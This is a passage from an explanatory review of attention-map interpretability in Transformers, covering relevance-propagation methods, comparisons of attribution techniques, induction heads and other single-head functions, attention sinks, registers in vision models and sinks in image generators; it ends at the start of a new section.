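Residual connections make step 2 difficult because they add two branches whose values can nearly cancel. If the values are 1,000 and −999, dividing a relevance of 1 in proportion gives the branches scores of 1,000 and −999, which have the right total but are useless. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the relevance so that neither branch receives more than the total. Step 3 removes negative results, so the final map cannot show evidence against the class.

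They tested the method on ViT-B, a Transformer that classifies images cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They erased between 10% and 90% of each image, starting with the pixels rated most relevant, and measured the area under the curve of the model's accuracy. A good map should make accuracy fall quickly, so a smaller area is better. The area was 17.0 for their method, 20.1 for rollout and 24.0 for raw attention. When they erased the least relevant pixels first, so that a larger area was better, the figures were 54.2, 53.1 and 45.6.

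The gap was wider when they compared the maps with outlines of the objects. The average IoU was 0.62 for their method, 0.55 for rollout and 0.46 for raw attention. Their method still scored 0.60 with only the last attention layer, so most of the improvement came from the relevance scores and gradients, not from combining layers.

### Passing relevance through the whole network

Layer-wise relevance propagation does without the rollout step and carries relevance all the way back to the input. The version by Achtibat and colleagues, AttnLRP, has a rule for each operation:

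- **Linear layers** divide relevance by contribution. If an output of 10 is the sum of 12 from one input and −2 from another, and its relevance is 5, the inputs receive 6 and −1.
- **Activation functions** change one number at a time, so the relevance passes through them unchanged.
- **The product of attention weights and values** sends half of the relevance to the weights and half to the values.
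- **The softmax** receives the half that went to the weights. AttnLRP replaces the softmax with a linear approximation to pass this relevance back to the scores, then divides it equally between queries and keys.

In AttnLRP, the softmax rule assigns part of the relevance to a constant term and passes only the rest back to the scores. The constant term accounts for the equal share that the softmax would give each token even if every score were 0.

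This method covers almost everything missing from an attention map, including negative evidence and the feed-forward layers, and takes about as much computation as one gradient. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that some earlier versions for Transformers did not pass relevance through the feed-forward layers. *Revisiting LRP* points out that the method still omits information about each token's position in the sequence, so some relevance never reaches any input.

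The equal split at each multiplication is also open to question, because the relevances can depend on how the multiplications are grouped. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 receives a relevance of 12 and the other numbers 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 receives 12 and the others 6 each, even though the function and the result are the same. Leave-one-out avoids this problem, because setting any of the three numbers to 0 lowers the result by 24 in both cases.

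You et al. found the same effect in a small network with linear attention, which can multiply either the queries and keys first or the keys and values first. Standard attention applies a softmax between the two multiplications, so a network cannot simply regroup them. The example shows that the rule is partly arbitrary, but not that it gives wrong results in an ordinary Transformer.

Their second experiment is more of a problem for AttnLRP. They fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews and compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an older method that treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. CP-LRP agreed more closely with leave-one-out, although AttnLRP does better in tests that insert or delete tokens in order of relevance.

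It is hard to say which result should count for more. Leave-one-out does not divide up credit. In the example, its three scores add up to 72 for an output of 24. It can also give a word no credit when another word supplies the same information. CP-LRP assigns no credit to the queries and keys, so it cannot explain why a head attended to one token over another.

### Recent comparisons

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, argue that attention maps are still useful once noise is filtered out. Rollout averages all the heads, so heads with flat maps can obscure the more selective ones. The paper's method runs rollout separately for each head, keeps only values that exceed that head's mean by a chosen number of standard deviations, and adds the filtered maps together. A class-specific version first multiplies the attention weights by their gradients.

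The method links each head to the head with the same number in the next layer, such as head 3 to head 3. This step is hard to justify, because every layer mixes the outputs of all its heads, so heads with the same number have no special connection.

The filter nevertheless performed well on a ViT-B model. Ayyar and colleagues scored each method by how much more damage resulted from erasing the regions it ranked most relevant first than from erasing the least relevant first. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, AttnLRP led with 8.69, followed by the class-specific filter with 8.33 and the plain filter with 8.05. A map that marked the centre of every image scored 1.26. On photographs of Mexican buildings, the class-specific filter scored 0.92 and AttnLRP 0.90, a negligible difference given that both scores had standard deviations above 1.

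The study also included records of where people looked in 284 of the building photographs. The correlation with these records was 0.49 for the class-specific filter, 0.42 for AttnLRP and 0.41 for rollout. This is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness, because the model may not use the parts of a building that people look at. The filter's clearest advantage was speed, at 0.03 seconds per image compared with 0.09 for AttnLRP.

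*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of 13 methods on eight image classifiers, using the same 1,000 photographs. One classifier was a convolutional network, an older design that slides small filters across an image, and the other seven were various kinds of Transformer. The table shows some of the results for ViT-B. Grad-CAM, designed for convolutional networks, uses gradients to weight the features in a late layer. RISE hides thousands of random parts of an image and records how the output changes.

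| Method | Brightest point falls inside the object's box | Change in the map after small changes to the image (lower is better) | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | 0.09 | −0.120 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.93 | −0.025 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 1.94 | 0.013 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.089 |

A different method scored best in each column, and those scores were also the best among all 13 methods. Rollout's stability means little, because its maps were nearly flat and had little room to change. Its brightest point fell inside the object's box only slightly more often than a random point would have (0.61).

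The faithfulness column should count least. Its estimates are all close to zero, and another faithfulness measure in the study could not distinguish the methods. Nishankar and colleagues also took the absolute value of every score, which made evidence against the answer look the same as evidence for it and so removed one of AttnLRP's main advantages.

Rollout and AttnLRP ran on only one of the eight classifiers. The newer Transformers have no classification token attending to the whole image, which Rollout needs, and the available AttnLRP software has no rules for their kinds of attention. Among methods that ran on every classifier, a method's ranking on one only weakly predicted its ranking on another, with an average correlation of 0.35. Grad-CAM's score for finding the object fell from 0.98 on the convolutional network to 0.55 on a Transformer with linear attention.

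The same method can give different results on the same type of model. Nishankar and colleagues found Grad-CAM the best of the 13 at locating objects on ViT-B, but Chefer and colleagues found it worse than raw attention, with an IoU of 0.41. Chefer and colleagues applied it to the last layer's attention weights, while Nishankar and colleagues applied it to the patch vectors entering that layer. The two studies also scored the maps differently, and a map with its brightest point on a dog can still match the dog's outline badly. Changing the software and the layer also cut Grad-CAM's instability on ViT-B from 1.94 to 0.27, a larger change than many of the differences between methods.

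*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that some disagreement between attribution methods is unavoidable because every method depends on assumptions, such as what it means for a word or patch to be absent. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It recommends publishing these assumptions with every heat map. For rollout, they would include averaging the heads and weighting attention and the residual connection equally.

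## What do the maps of single attention heads reveal?

The map of a single attention head can show a pattern regular enough to suggest what the head does, and experiments have confirmed the suggested function for some heads. These heads are the best argument for looking at attention maps, and methods that average over heads hide their patterns. But a head with a regular pattern may also do other jobs, or have little effect on the output.

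### Early catalogues

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, a tool that draws attention weights as lines between words and shows all of a model's heads as thumbnails. In the language model GPT-2, one head linked each word to the word before it, and others picked out list items or acronyms. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question", one head linked "She" to "nurse" and "He" to "doctor", a possible sign of gender bias. The tool also displays the entries of the query and key vectors. In one head, attention faded with distance and the queries were almost the same for every word, so the pattern hardly depended on the words themselves. Mondal and Jagtap note that people still widely use attention weights for debugging.

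Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, checked such patterns against grammar. For each of BERT's 144 heads, they took the most heavily weighted other word as the head's guess at a grammatical partner. They scored the guesses on annotated newspaper text and compared them with always guessing the word at a fixed distance, such as one place to the right:

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
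|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("the dog") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb and direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Verb and subject | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying a noun ("stock market") | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

BERT learned these patterns without any grammatical labels. But no head did well on grammar as a whole, and the result for noun pairs is no better than guessing the next word. A small classifier that combined all the heads with information about the words found the right grammatical partner 77% of the time. The heads together therefore contain much more grammar than any one of them, but none of these results show that BERT uses the patterns.

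Removing heads is a more direct test. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models with 48 heads in the encoder, the half that reads the source sentence. They identified heads that attended to a neighbouring word, heads that followed a grammatical relation, and one head in the first layer that attended to the rarest words. They then continued training with a penalty for every active head. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered an English–Russian model's score by only 0.15 points of BLEU, a measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 100. The positional and grammatical heads were removed last. Because the encoder was still learning, the remaining heads may have taken over some of what the removed heads did.

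In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from trained models without training them further. In a large translation model, only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder changed the BLEU score significantly when removed alone, and half of those removals improved it. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of that model's heads, or 40% of BERT's, before performance dropped noticeably. Performance fell sharply when they removed more. Reducing the last cross-attention layer to a single head lowered the translation model's BLEU score of 36 by at least 13.5 points. Removing heads one at a time can therefore make them look less important than they are, since two heads that do the same job will each seem unnecessary.

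### How an induction head works

The best-understood pattern belongs to the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer Transformers with no feed-forward layers. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A later appears again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. For the sequence A B C D A, it works as follows:

1. **An earlier head copies each token's predecessor.** This previous-token head attends from every token to the one before it. The vector at B now contains "preceded by A" as well as B's own identity. The vector at C contains "preceded by B", and so on.
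2. **The induction head finds the match.** At the second A, its query has a large dot product with any key that contains "preceded by A". Only the key at B does, so B receives most of the weight.
3. **The induction head copies what it finds.** The value vector at B carries B's identity, and the head's output raises the score of B as the next token.

The mechanism needs two layers because an attention score depends only on the vectors at two positions. Without the earlier head, the vector at B would not contain the information that A came before it. The rule also works for sequences of random tokens, so the head is not recalling familiar phrases.

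The induction head's map shows a bright square linking the second A to B, which correctly identifies the source of the prediction. It doesn't show that B received the weight because the token before it was also A. The previous-token head's map is even less informative, because it doesn't show that a later head depends on that head's output.

### Evidence that induction heads matter

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in language models. By in-context learning, they meant how much a model's predictions improve as it gets further into a text, which they measured by comparing its predictions of the 50th and 500th tokens. Their evidence came from 34 Transformers and more than 50,000 removals of attention heads.

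In-context learning appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before then, the model predicted the 500th token better than the 50th by less than 0.15 nats, a unit of prediction error. Afterward the gap was about 0.4 nats, which means the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form them, never developed much in-context learning.

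Since other changes in the same period could explain this coincidence, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key. This change gave a single layer the information that the earlier head normally supplies. With it, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner than they did without it.

In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For small models with feed-forward layers, Olsson and colleagues thought the evidence only suggested that induction heads were the main cause. They did not run removal experiments on their largest models, so the evidence there was mainly correlational. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found heads that copied random sequences and also performed more abstract tasks. One linked words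 in a sentence to the matching place in its translation. Another attended to earlier examples of the same category, with about 65% of its attention weight on the correct positions.

Later research supports part of the claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes language models that learned to predict artificial token sequences from context. Removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and severely impaired one with 3 billion. Removing equal numbers of other heads had little effect. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that changes along three dimensions of a simplified Transformer's parameter space accounted for the formation of an induction head on a minimal task, and that the time this took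 grew with the square of the text's length.

### Where a head attends and what it moves

Elhage and colleagues divide each head into two circuits. If x is the vector at the token receiving information and y is the vector at a possible source, the two circuits compute

query-key circuit: score = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y

output-value circuit: information moved = W_O W_V y

W_Q, W_K and W_V are the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and W_O is the head's output matrix. An attention map shows only the result of the query-key circuit, after scaling and the softmax. In an induction head, this circuit finds the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and the output-value circuit copies it.

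A head computes where to attend separately from what to output, and this can cause errors. Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer model in which a head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep", to help complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The output-value circuit receives only "keep", so it raises the scores of "mind" and "bay" equally whether the current word is "in" or "at". The head therefore also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely, even though its attention map would look sensible.

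*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced both circuits through several heads in GPT-2. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Ana and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to", where the answer is "Ana". Some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads use this information to change the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to "Tom" and copy "Ana" to the output. Negative name mover heads write in the opposite direction and make the model less confident. An attention map does not show whether a head raises or lowers the score of the name it attends to.

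### Why a tidy map can mislead

Concentrated attention does not make a head important. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) compares heads in a Transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in the first layer had equally concentrated attention, but only one had a large effect when removed, about five times that of any other head in any layer.

One head may also do several unrelated jobs. In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues examined a head that earlier research had linked to measuring the length of a line of text. It attended from one line break to the previous one, but it also joined the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". A researcher who tested it only on line breaks would have given it a name that left out the other two patterns. The pattern for years also had an unexpected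 limit, as it was strong only for years from 1000 to 1986.

A single job may also involve many heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) identified a group of 443 heads involved in repeating earlier sequences, out of the 1,024 in the open language model Pythia-2.8B. Removing the group eliminated 97.1% of the model's improvement on repeated random text, while removing 443 other heads eliminated 2.9%. The map of one induction head would show only a small part of this activity.

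Removing heads can mislead as well, because the rest of the model may compensate. In the GPT-2 circuit, backup name movers start copying the name when researchers disable the regular ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such backups by measuring how much more a head matters once the main heads are removed. This measure correlated positively with how much the heads actually compensated in 11 of 12 tests, which included tests on induction heads.

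*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent repair often has a cause other than spare heads taking over. Suppose the name movers add 10 points to a name's score, and an opposing head that responds to them subtracts 4. Removing the name movers also removes the opposition, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10. On the GPT-2 task, all seven heads that fitted the paper's account were opposing heads of this kind.

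Both effects can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time, all of which retrieve information from earlier in the input. The backup heads then contributed more, and the opposing heads' effect fell almost to zero. A small change after removing a head is therefore weak evidence that the head was idle. Some of the heads that seemed dispensable in 2019 may have had backups.

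### Explaining why a head attends

An attention map shows the weight between two tokens but not the reason for it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) presents a method of looking for the reason in the vectors at the two positions. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is a direction in the vector space that ideally corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as "name of an aunt or uncle".

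Because a score is a dot product, it can be expanded into a sum over pairs of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the formula

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ zⱼ sᵢⱼ + bias terms

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the strengths of feature i at the query position and feature j at the key position, and sᵢⱼ is how strongly the head's matrices connect them. If the strengths are 2 and 3 and the connection is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. A negative connection would reduce attention. In practice there is also an error term, because the features never reproduce the vectors exactly.

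Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completed with "Sally". The features suggested that the relevant heads matched names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally" in these heads, the model predicted common aunt names instead. They had to change roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention fixed, which suggests that the other heads had been compensating for the change.

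In another experiment, Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. They expected it to work out the banana's colour and compare that with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the colour was right for a banana, and a different set did so when it was wrong. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries moved attention from the first set to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A map averaged over all the heads might have looked much the same for both colours.

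Luger and colleagues extended this approach to ordinary text in 2026. In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The features that produced the attention score represented the words' shared vowel sound. The head then copied the line break, acting as an induction head that matched sounds instead of tokens. Luger and colleagues also revisited a head that Kamath and colleagues had found to select answers to multiple-choice questions. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text was a multiple-choice question. The head seemed to copy whatever content the model had marked as relevant, but Luger and colleagues were not fully convinced that it had a single function.

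To test another head, they wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of them did not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The head behaved less consistently in ordinary text, so this pattern describes only part of what it does.

Some researchers avoid sparse autoencoders, whose errors can hide part of the explanation. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds features in queries and keys without training another network. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) uses the singular vectors of each head's own matrices, and finds that attention in Pythia generally comes to depend on fewer components during training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025)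 trains the model further so that fewer attention links remain to be explained.

Feature-level accounts still explain a token's attention score more fully than its attention weight, because the weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. Kamath and colleagues' method can list the features that lowered another token's score, but a person has to find the important ones. A single head may also be the wrong unit to explain. Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours are spread over several heads in a way that no single head's map would reveal, although they know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

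## Why does attention collect on tokens that carry little meaning?

Attention collects on such tokens mainly because a head has no way to switch off. An induction head, for example, has nothing to copy when the current word hasn't appeared earlier in the text, but its weights must still add up to 1. During training, language models turn one token, usually the first in the text, into an attention sink that takes up this unused attention. Its value vector is so short that attending to it adds almost nothing to the head's output.

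Image models have sinks too, but these can hold information about the whole picture. A bright spot on a seemingly empty token may therefore mean that a head is idle, or that the model has stored information there.

### The first token in language models

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named this phenomenon the "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while looking for a way to run chatbots with less memory. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and keeping only the most recent ones saves memory. With only the most recent tokens kept, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity measures prediction error, and a value of 5 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 lowered perplexity to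 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the meaning of the original tokens hardly mattered.

The collapse occurs because the softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1. If the first tokens receive 0.9 of the attention, removing them raises the total weight on the remaining tokens from 0.1 to 1. Each remaining weight grows tenfold, so the head passes on ten times as much of those tokens' content.

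Xiao and colleagues suggested that the first tokens become sinks because every later token can attend to them. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token also has no earlier tokens to attend to. Its vector is therefore the same whatever text follows.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, studied the sink in LLaMA3-8B. The first token's key vector is short, but it points in nearly the same direction as most queries, which gives it a high score. Its value vector is much shorter than average. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of its attention on average. By this measure, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. No heads had one on a text made of a single repeated token, because all the positions then had identical vectors and shared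 the attention.

They also trained small models with different versions of attention. One version added a learned key that belonged to no token. Another replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores.

| Version of attention | Heads with a sink on the first token | Heads with a sink on the added key | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
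| Softmax | 18.2% | – | 3.73 |
| Softmax, added key with a value of zero | 0.0% | 73.3% | 3.72 |
| Softmax, added key with a long, fixed value vector | 25.9% | 1.5% | 3.71 |
| Sigmoid | 0.4% | – | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1 | 30.2% | – | 3.74 |

The added key became the sink when attending to it contributed nothing. When it had a value vector that the model could not easily cancel, the sink returned to the first token. The last two rows are the best evidence that the fixed total causes sinks, since sinks almost vanished without the fixed total and returned when it was present. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the sigmoid cut the share of heads with a sink from 45.1% to 2.5%, although prediction error rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

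### Are sinks useful?

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) argues that sinks keep a model from mixing its tokens too much. When a deep model processes a long text, repeated mixing could make the tokens' vectors too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to the sink leaves those vectors almost unchanged.

For example, one head in the language model Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start-of-text token, a marker at the beginning of the input. The apostrophe has the longest value vector in the example and the start token has the shortest, so the head makes a large change when it attends to the apostrophe and hardly any when it attends to the start token.

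Barbero and colleagues also found more sinks in larger models. The share of heads that gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention was 46% in LLaMA 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Gu and colleagues had seen a clear increase with size in only one family of models, but their threshold was lower, and nearly every head in LLaMA3-8B already passed it. In small models that Barbero and colleagues trained, sinks were almost absent when the training texts were 128 tokens long and became common with longer texts. This fits both their argument and the simpler explanation, because a longer text contains more irrelevant tokens that a head should not attend to.

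Their most direct test changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B. The change spread further through the other tokens' vectors without the start token. However, removing that token can disrupt a model in other ways. In one of their small models, which had always seen a start token in training, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. Part of the extra spread in Gemma may come from such disruption.

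Sinks are probably useful to a model that uses softmax, but the sigmoid models predict text about as well without them. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) cites a proof by Ran-Milo that softmax attention needs sinks for certain tasks in which a head must act only when a trigger appears. The apostrophe head behaves much like the heads in those tasks.

### Giving heads an off switch

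If sinks exist because heads cannot switch off, letting them do so should remove the sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* by multiplying each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the vector of the token receiving the information. A gate near 0 discards the output, whichever tokens the head attended to.

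Adding gates to the heads' outputs in a model with 15 billion parameters reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and improved perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. The gates averaged only 0.12, so the model discarded most of what its heads produced. When Qiu and colleagues restricted the gates to values between 0.5 and 1, so they could never close, the first token still received 45.1%. Gates on the value vectors depend on the token that sends the information, not the one that receives it, and they left 29.7% on the first token. The sink disappeared only when the model could discard a head's output based on the current token.

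Gating makes attention maps cleaner but creates a new way to misread them. A gated head's attention weights still add up to 1 when its gate is closed, so its map may highlight a sensible word whose content the gate then blocks. In a model without gating, a bright sink would at least be a sign that the head was doing little.

### Stray bright spots in vision models

Attention maps of vision Transformers often show how much the classification token attends to each patch of a photograph. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues noticed in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that these maps had isolated bright spots in plain background areas in several leading models. In the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled images, the spots coincided with the roughly 2% of patch vectors that were about ten times as long as the others.

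Darcet and colleagues tested what these long vectors contained by training simple classifiers on single patches. The classifiers identified a patch's position 22.8% of the time from a long vector, compared with 41.7% from an ordinary one. But they identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time from a long vector, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary one. The model had apparently discarded information about the background patch and used the space to store information about the whole image.

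They therefore trained new models with registers, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image and that the model discards at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, although they used four in most experiments. DINOv2's accuracy at classifying photographs rose slightly, from 84.3% to 84.8%. A method that finds objects using the model's internal vectors improved much more, succeeding on 55.4% of images in one test, up from 35.3%. The same method did slightly worse with OpenCLIP, which learns from captioned images.

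*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of this research, confirmed that the long vectors appear mostly in plain areas, and found them in smaller models too. But in one version of DINOv2, the brightest spot on the attention map did not coincide with an unusually long vector. Similarly, when Qiu and colleagues added gates to the value vectors in a language model, the largest numbers inside the model fell from about 1,050 to 125, but the first token remained a sink. A bright spot on an attention map therefore does not by itself show that a model is using a patch for storage.

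Registers do not need training. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the long vectors in OpenCLIP to fewer than ten neurons in one feed-forward layer. They could move the bright spots anywhere, even into the shape of a heart, by copying these neurons' activity to chosen patches and setting it to zero elsewhere. To make an untrained register, they added one blank token to the input and moved the activity there.

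Moving the activity cleaned up the maps without retraining and left OpenCLIP's accuracy at 71.3%. Deleting it cut performance by about 20%, so the model depended on the stored information but not on which patch held it. With DINOv2, the object-finding method improved from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% reached with trained registers.

Jiang and colleagues also used the effect to hide misleading text. Photographs of one object with the name of another written on them fooled CLIP, a related model, 50.5% of the time. Moving the long vectors onto the writing reduced this to 7.5%, which shows that the patches under a bright spot had lost their own content.

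### Sinks in image generators

Diffusion models have no fixed first token that all later tokens must rely on, since image tokens can attend in every direction. Wu and Summa looked for sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 on 553 prompts, counting the token that received the most attention in each head at each denoising step as the sink. In a middle layer, the sink received 9.5% of the attention on average, compared with 1.9% in an early layer and 5.1% in a late one. It was almost never the first token. In more than 99.9% of cases it was a text token, although this is partly because the average covers thousands of image positions, all of which attend to the text.

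They then masked the top token in every head of the middle layer. CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches its prompt, did not change measurably, and scores from two models trained to predict people's preferences showed no loss of quality. Masking the top token in three layers at once gave the same result, as did a smaller test on SDXL, an older model with separate cross-attention.

The images did change, however. In a separate test on 64 prompts, Wu and Summa masked the same top token in all heads and measured how different the new image looked from the original, on a scale where 0 means identical. The average difference was 0.35, compared with 0.05 for masking a random token. This gap shows that the sink affects the image, but the comparison is uneven because a random token usually receives very little attention, so masking it removes much less.

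The unchanged scores are also limited evidence, because CLIP can miss errors of detail and the unmasked layers could have supplied the same information. When Wu and Summa masked 10 or 50 tokens, one of the preference scores fell more than it did under random masking, though the images still matched the prompt about as well.

*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) compared two diffusion models, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, with Infinity-2B, which builds an image in stages from coarse to fine. In the diffusion models, sinks were common at certain text positions, at the boundary between text and image tokens, and in a corner of the image. The most common sink in FLUX.1 received the most attention in 13% of heads. In Infinity-2B, the first token received the most attention in 38% of heads and was among the top five in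 all of them. In each model, single tokens dominated the attention of only about 3% to 5% of heads. These heads were largely the same for short and long prompts, but in the diffusion models the tokens they attended to varied much more when prompts were long.

The researchers changed the 50 heads with the most concentrated attention in three ways. The table shows the average change in four scores for image quality and match with the prompt:

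| Change | FLUX.1 | Z-Image | Infinity-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage attention to the sink tokens | −0.2% | −0.4% | −2.8% |
| Set the sink tokens' value vectors to zero | −0.7% | −0.6% | −5.5% |
| Remove the heads completely | −4.2% | −2.4% | −6.6% |

Removing heads with attention sinks did more harm than changing the sink tokens, but much of this harm had little to do with sinks. In Z-Image, removing 50 random heads lowered the scores by 1.8%, and removing the 50 heads with the least concentrated attention lowered them by 1.6%. The heads with sinks are only slightly more important than others.

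Removing whole tokens gave a much clearer difference between the models. Without three of its most common sink tokens, FLUX.1 scored 64.8 instead of 67.1 on GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the requested objects, colours and numbers of objects. Infinity-2B fell from 64.6 to 11.4 without its first token, but scored 62.9 when that token was removed only from the fourth stage onwards. The token represents the whole image at its coarsest scale, so the early stages probably attend to it for its content, and it may not be a sink by the usual definition.

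Li and colleagues also added a trained register to FLUX.1. The GenEval score rose to 68.9, but the register received the most attention in only 0.5% of heads, and the old sinks barely weakened. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come from moving the sinks. Some generators may already have something like registers in their input, such as the fixed template words that surround every prompt in Qwen-Image.

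Diffusion language models fill in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Wu and Summa report that Rulli and colleagues (2025) found that the sinks in these models move during generation and that suppressing them does little harm. These findings resemble the results for image diffusion more than those for ordinary language models. The sinks may still be useful, since Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that they limit mixing in these models too, although their changing position is a disadvantage.

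### Reading and displaying sinks

High attention to a token does not by itself show that the token's content mattered. However, a token labeled a sink is not necessarily empty. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent evidence that sinks in models for images and text carry structured information about the whole input.

A simple way to check for an attention sink is to run the model on unrelated inputs. If the same position still receives high attention even for random words, as in LLaMA3-8B, that position is probably a sink. The check is less reliable for diffusion models because their sinks can change position with the prompt and the denoising step.

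Sinks are also a problem for the display itself. If the colour scale runs up to the sink's weight, everything else may be too dark to read, as Baxevanakis and colleagues note for vision models. A common solution, which *CoCoNO* applies to the start-of-text token, is to hide the sink and rescale the remaining weights. But rescaling can make an idle head look busy:

| | Start token | "cat" | "sat" | "mat" |
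|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, actual weights | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Head B, actual weights | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Either head, start token hidden and weights rescaled | – | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Head B gives the three words nine times as much attention as head A, but their rescaled maps are identical. Rescaling each head before averaging many of them makes the problem worse, because idle heads then count as much as active ones, and most heads in a large language model may be nearly idle at any given position. Researchers could avoid this by hiding the sink without rescaling, using one colour scale for all heads and stating how much attention the map leaves out.

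Registers clean up a map by changing the model instead of the display, so the new map comes from a slightly different computation. A cleaner map also does not always outline an object more accurately. When Jiang and colleagues compared DINOv2's maps with outlines drawn by people, the average IoU was 38.3% for the original model, 38.9% with the untrained register and 33.9% for a separately trained model with registers. The separately trained model did classify more pixels correctly, 91.4% compared with 87.6% for the original.

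The untrained register can still make a model's mistakes easier to see. Jiang and colleagues added one to the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and LLaVA's average score on eight tests stayed at 46.2. In one example, the model was asked about the man closest to the camera. Stray bright spots cluttered the attention map until they added the register, and then the map showed that the model was attending to the wrong place.

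## Do attention maps show where a prompt word appears in a generated image?

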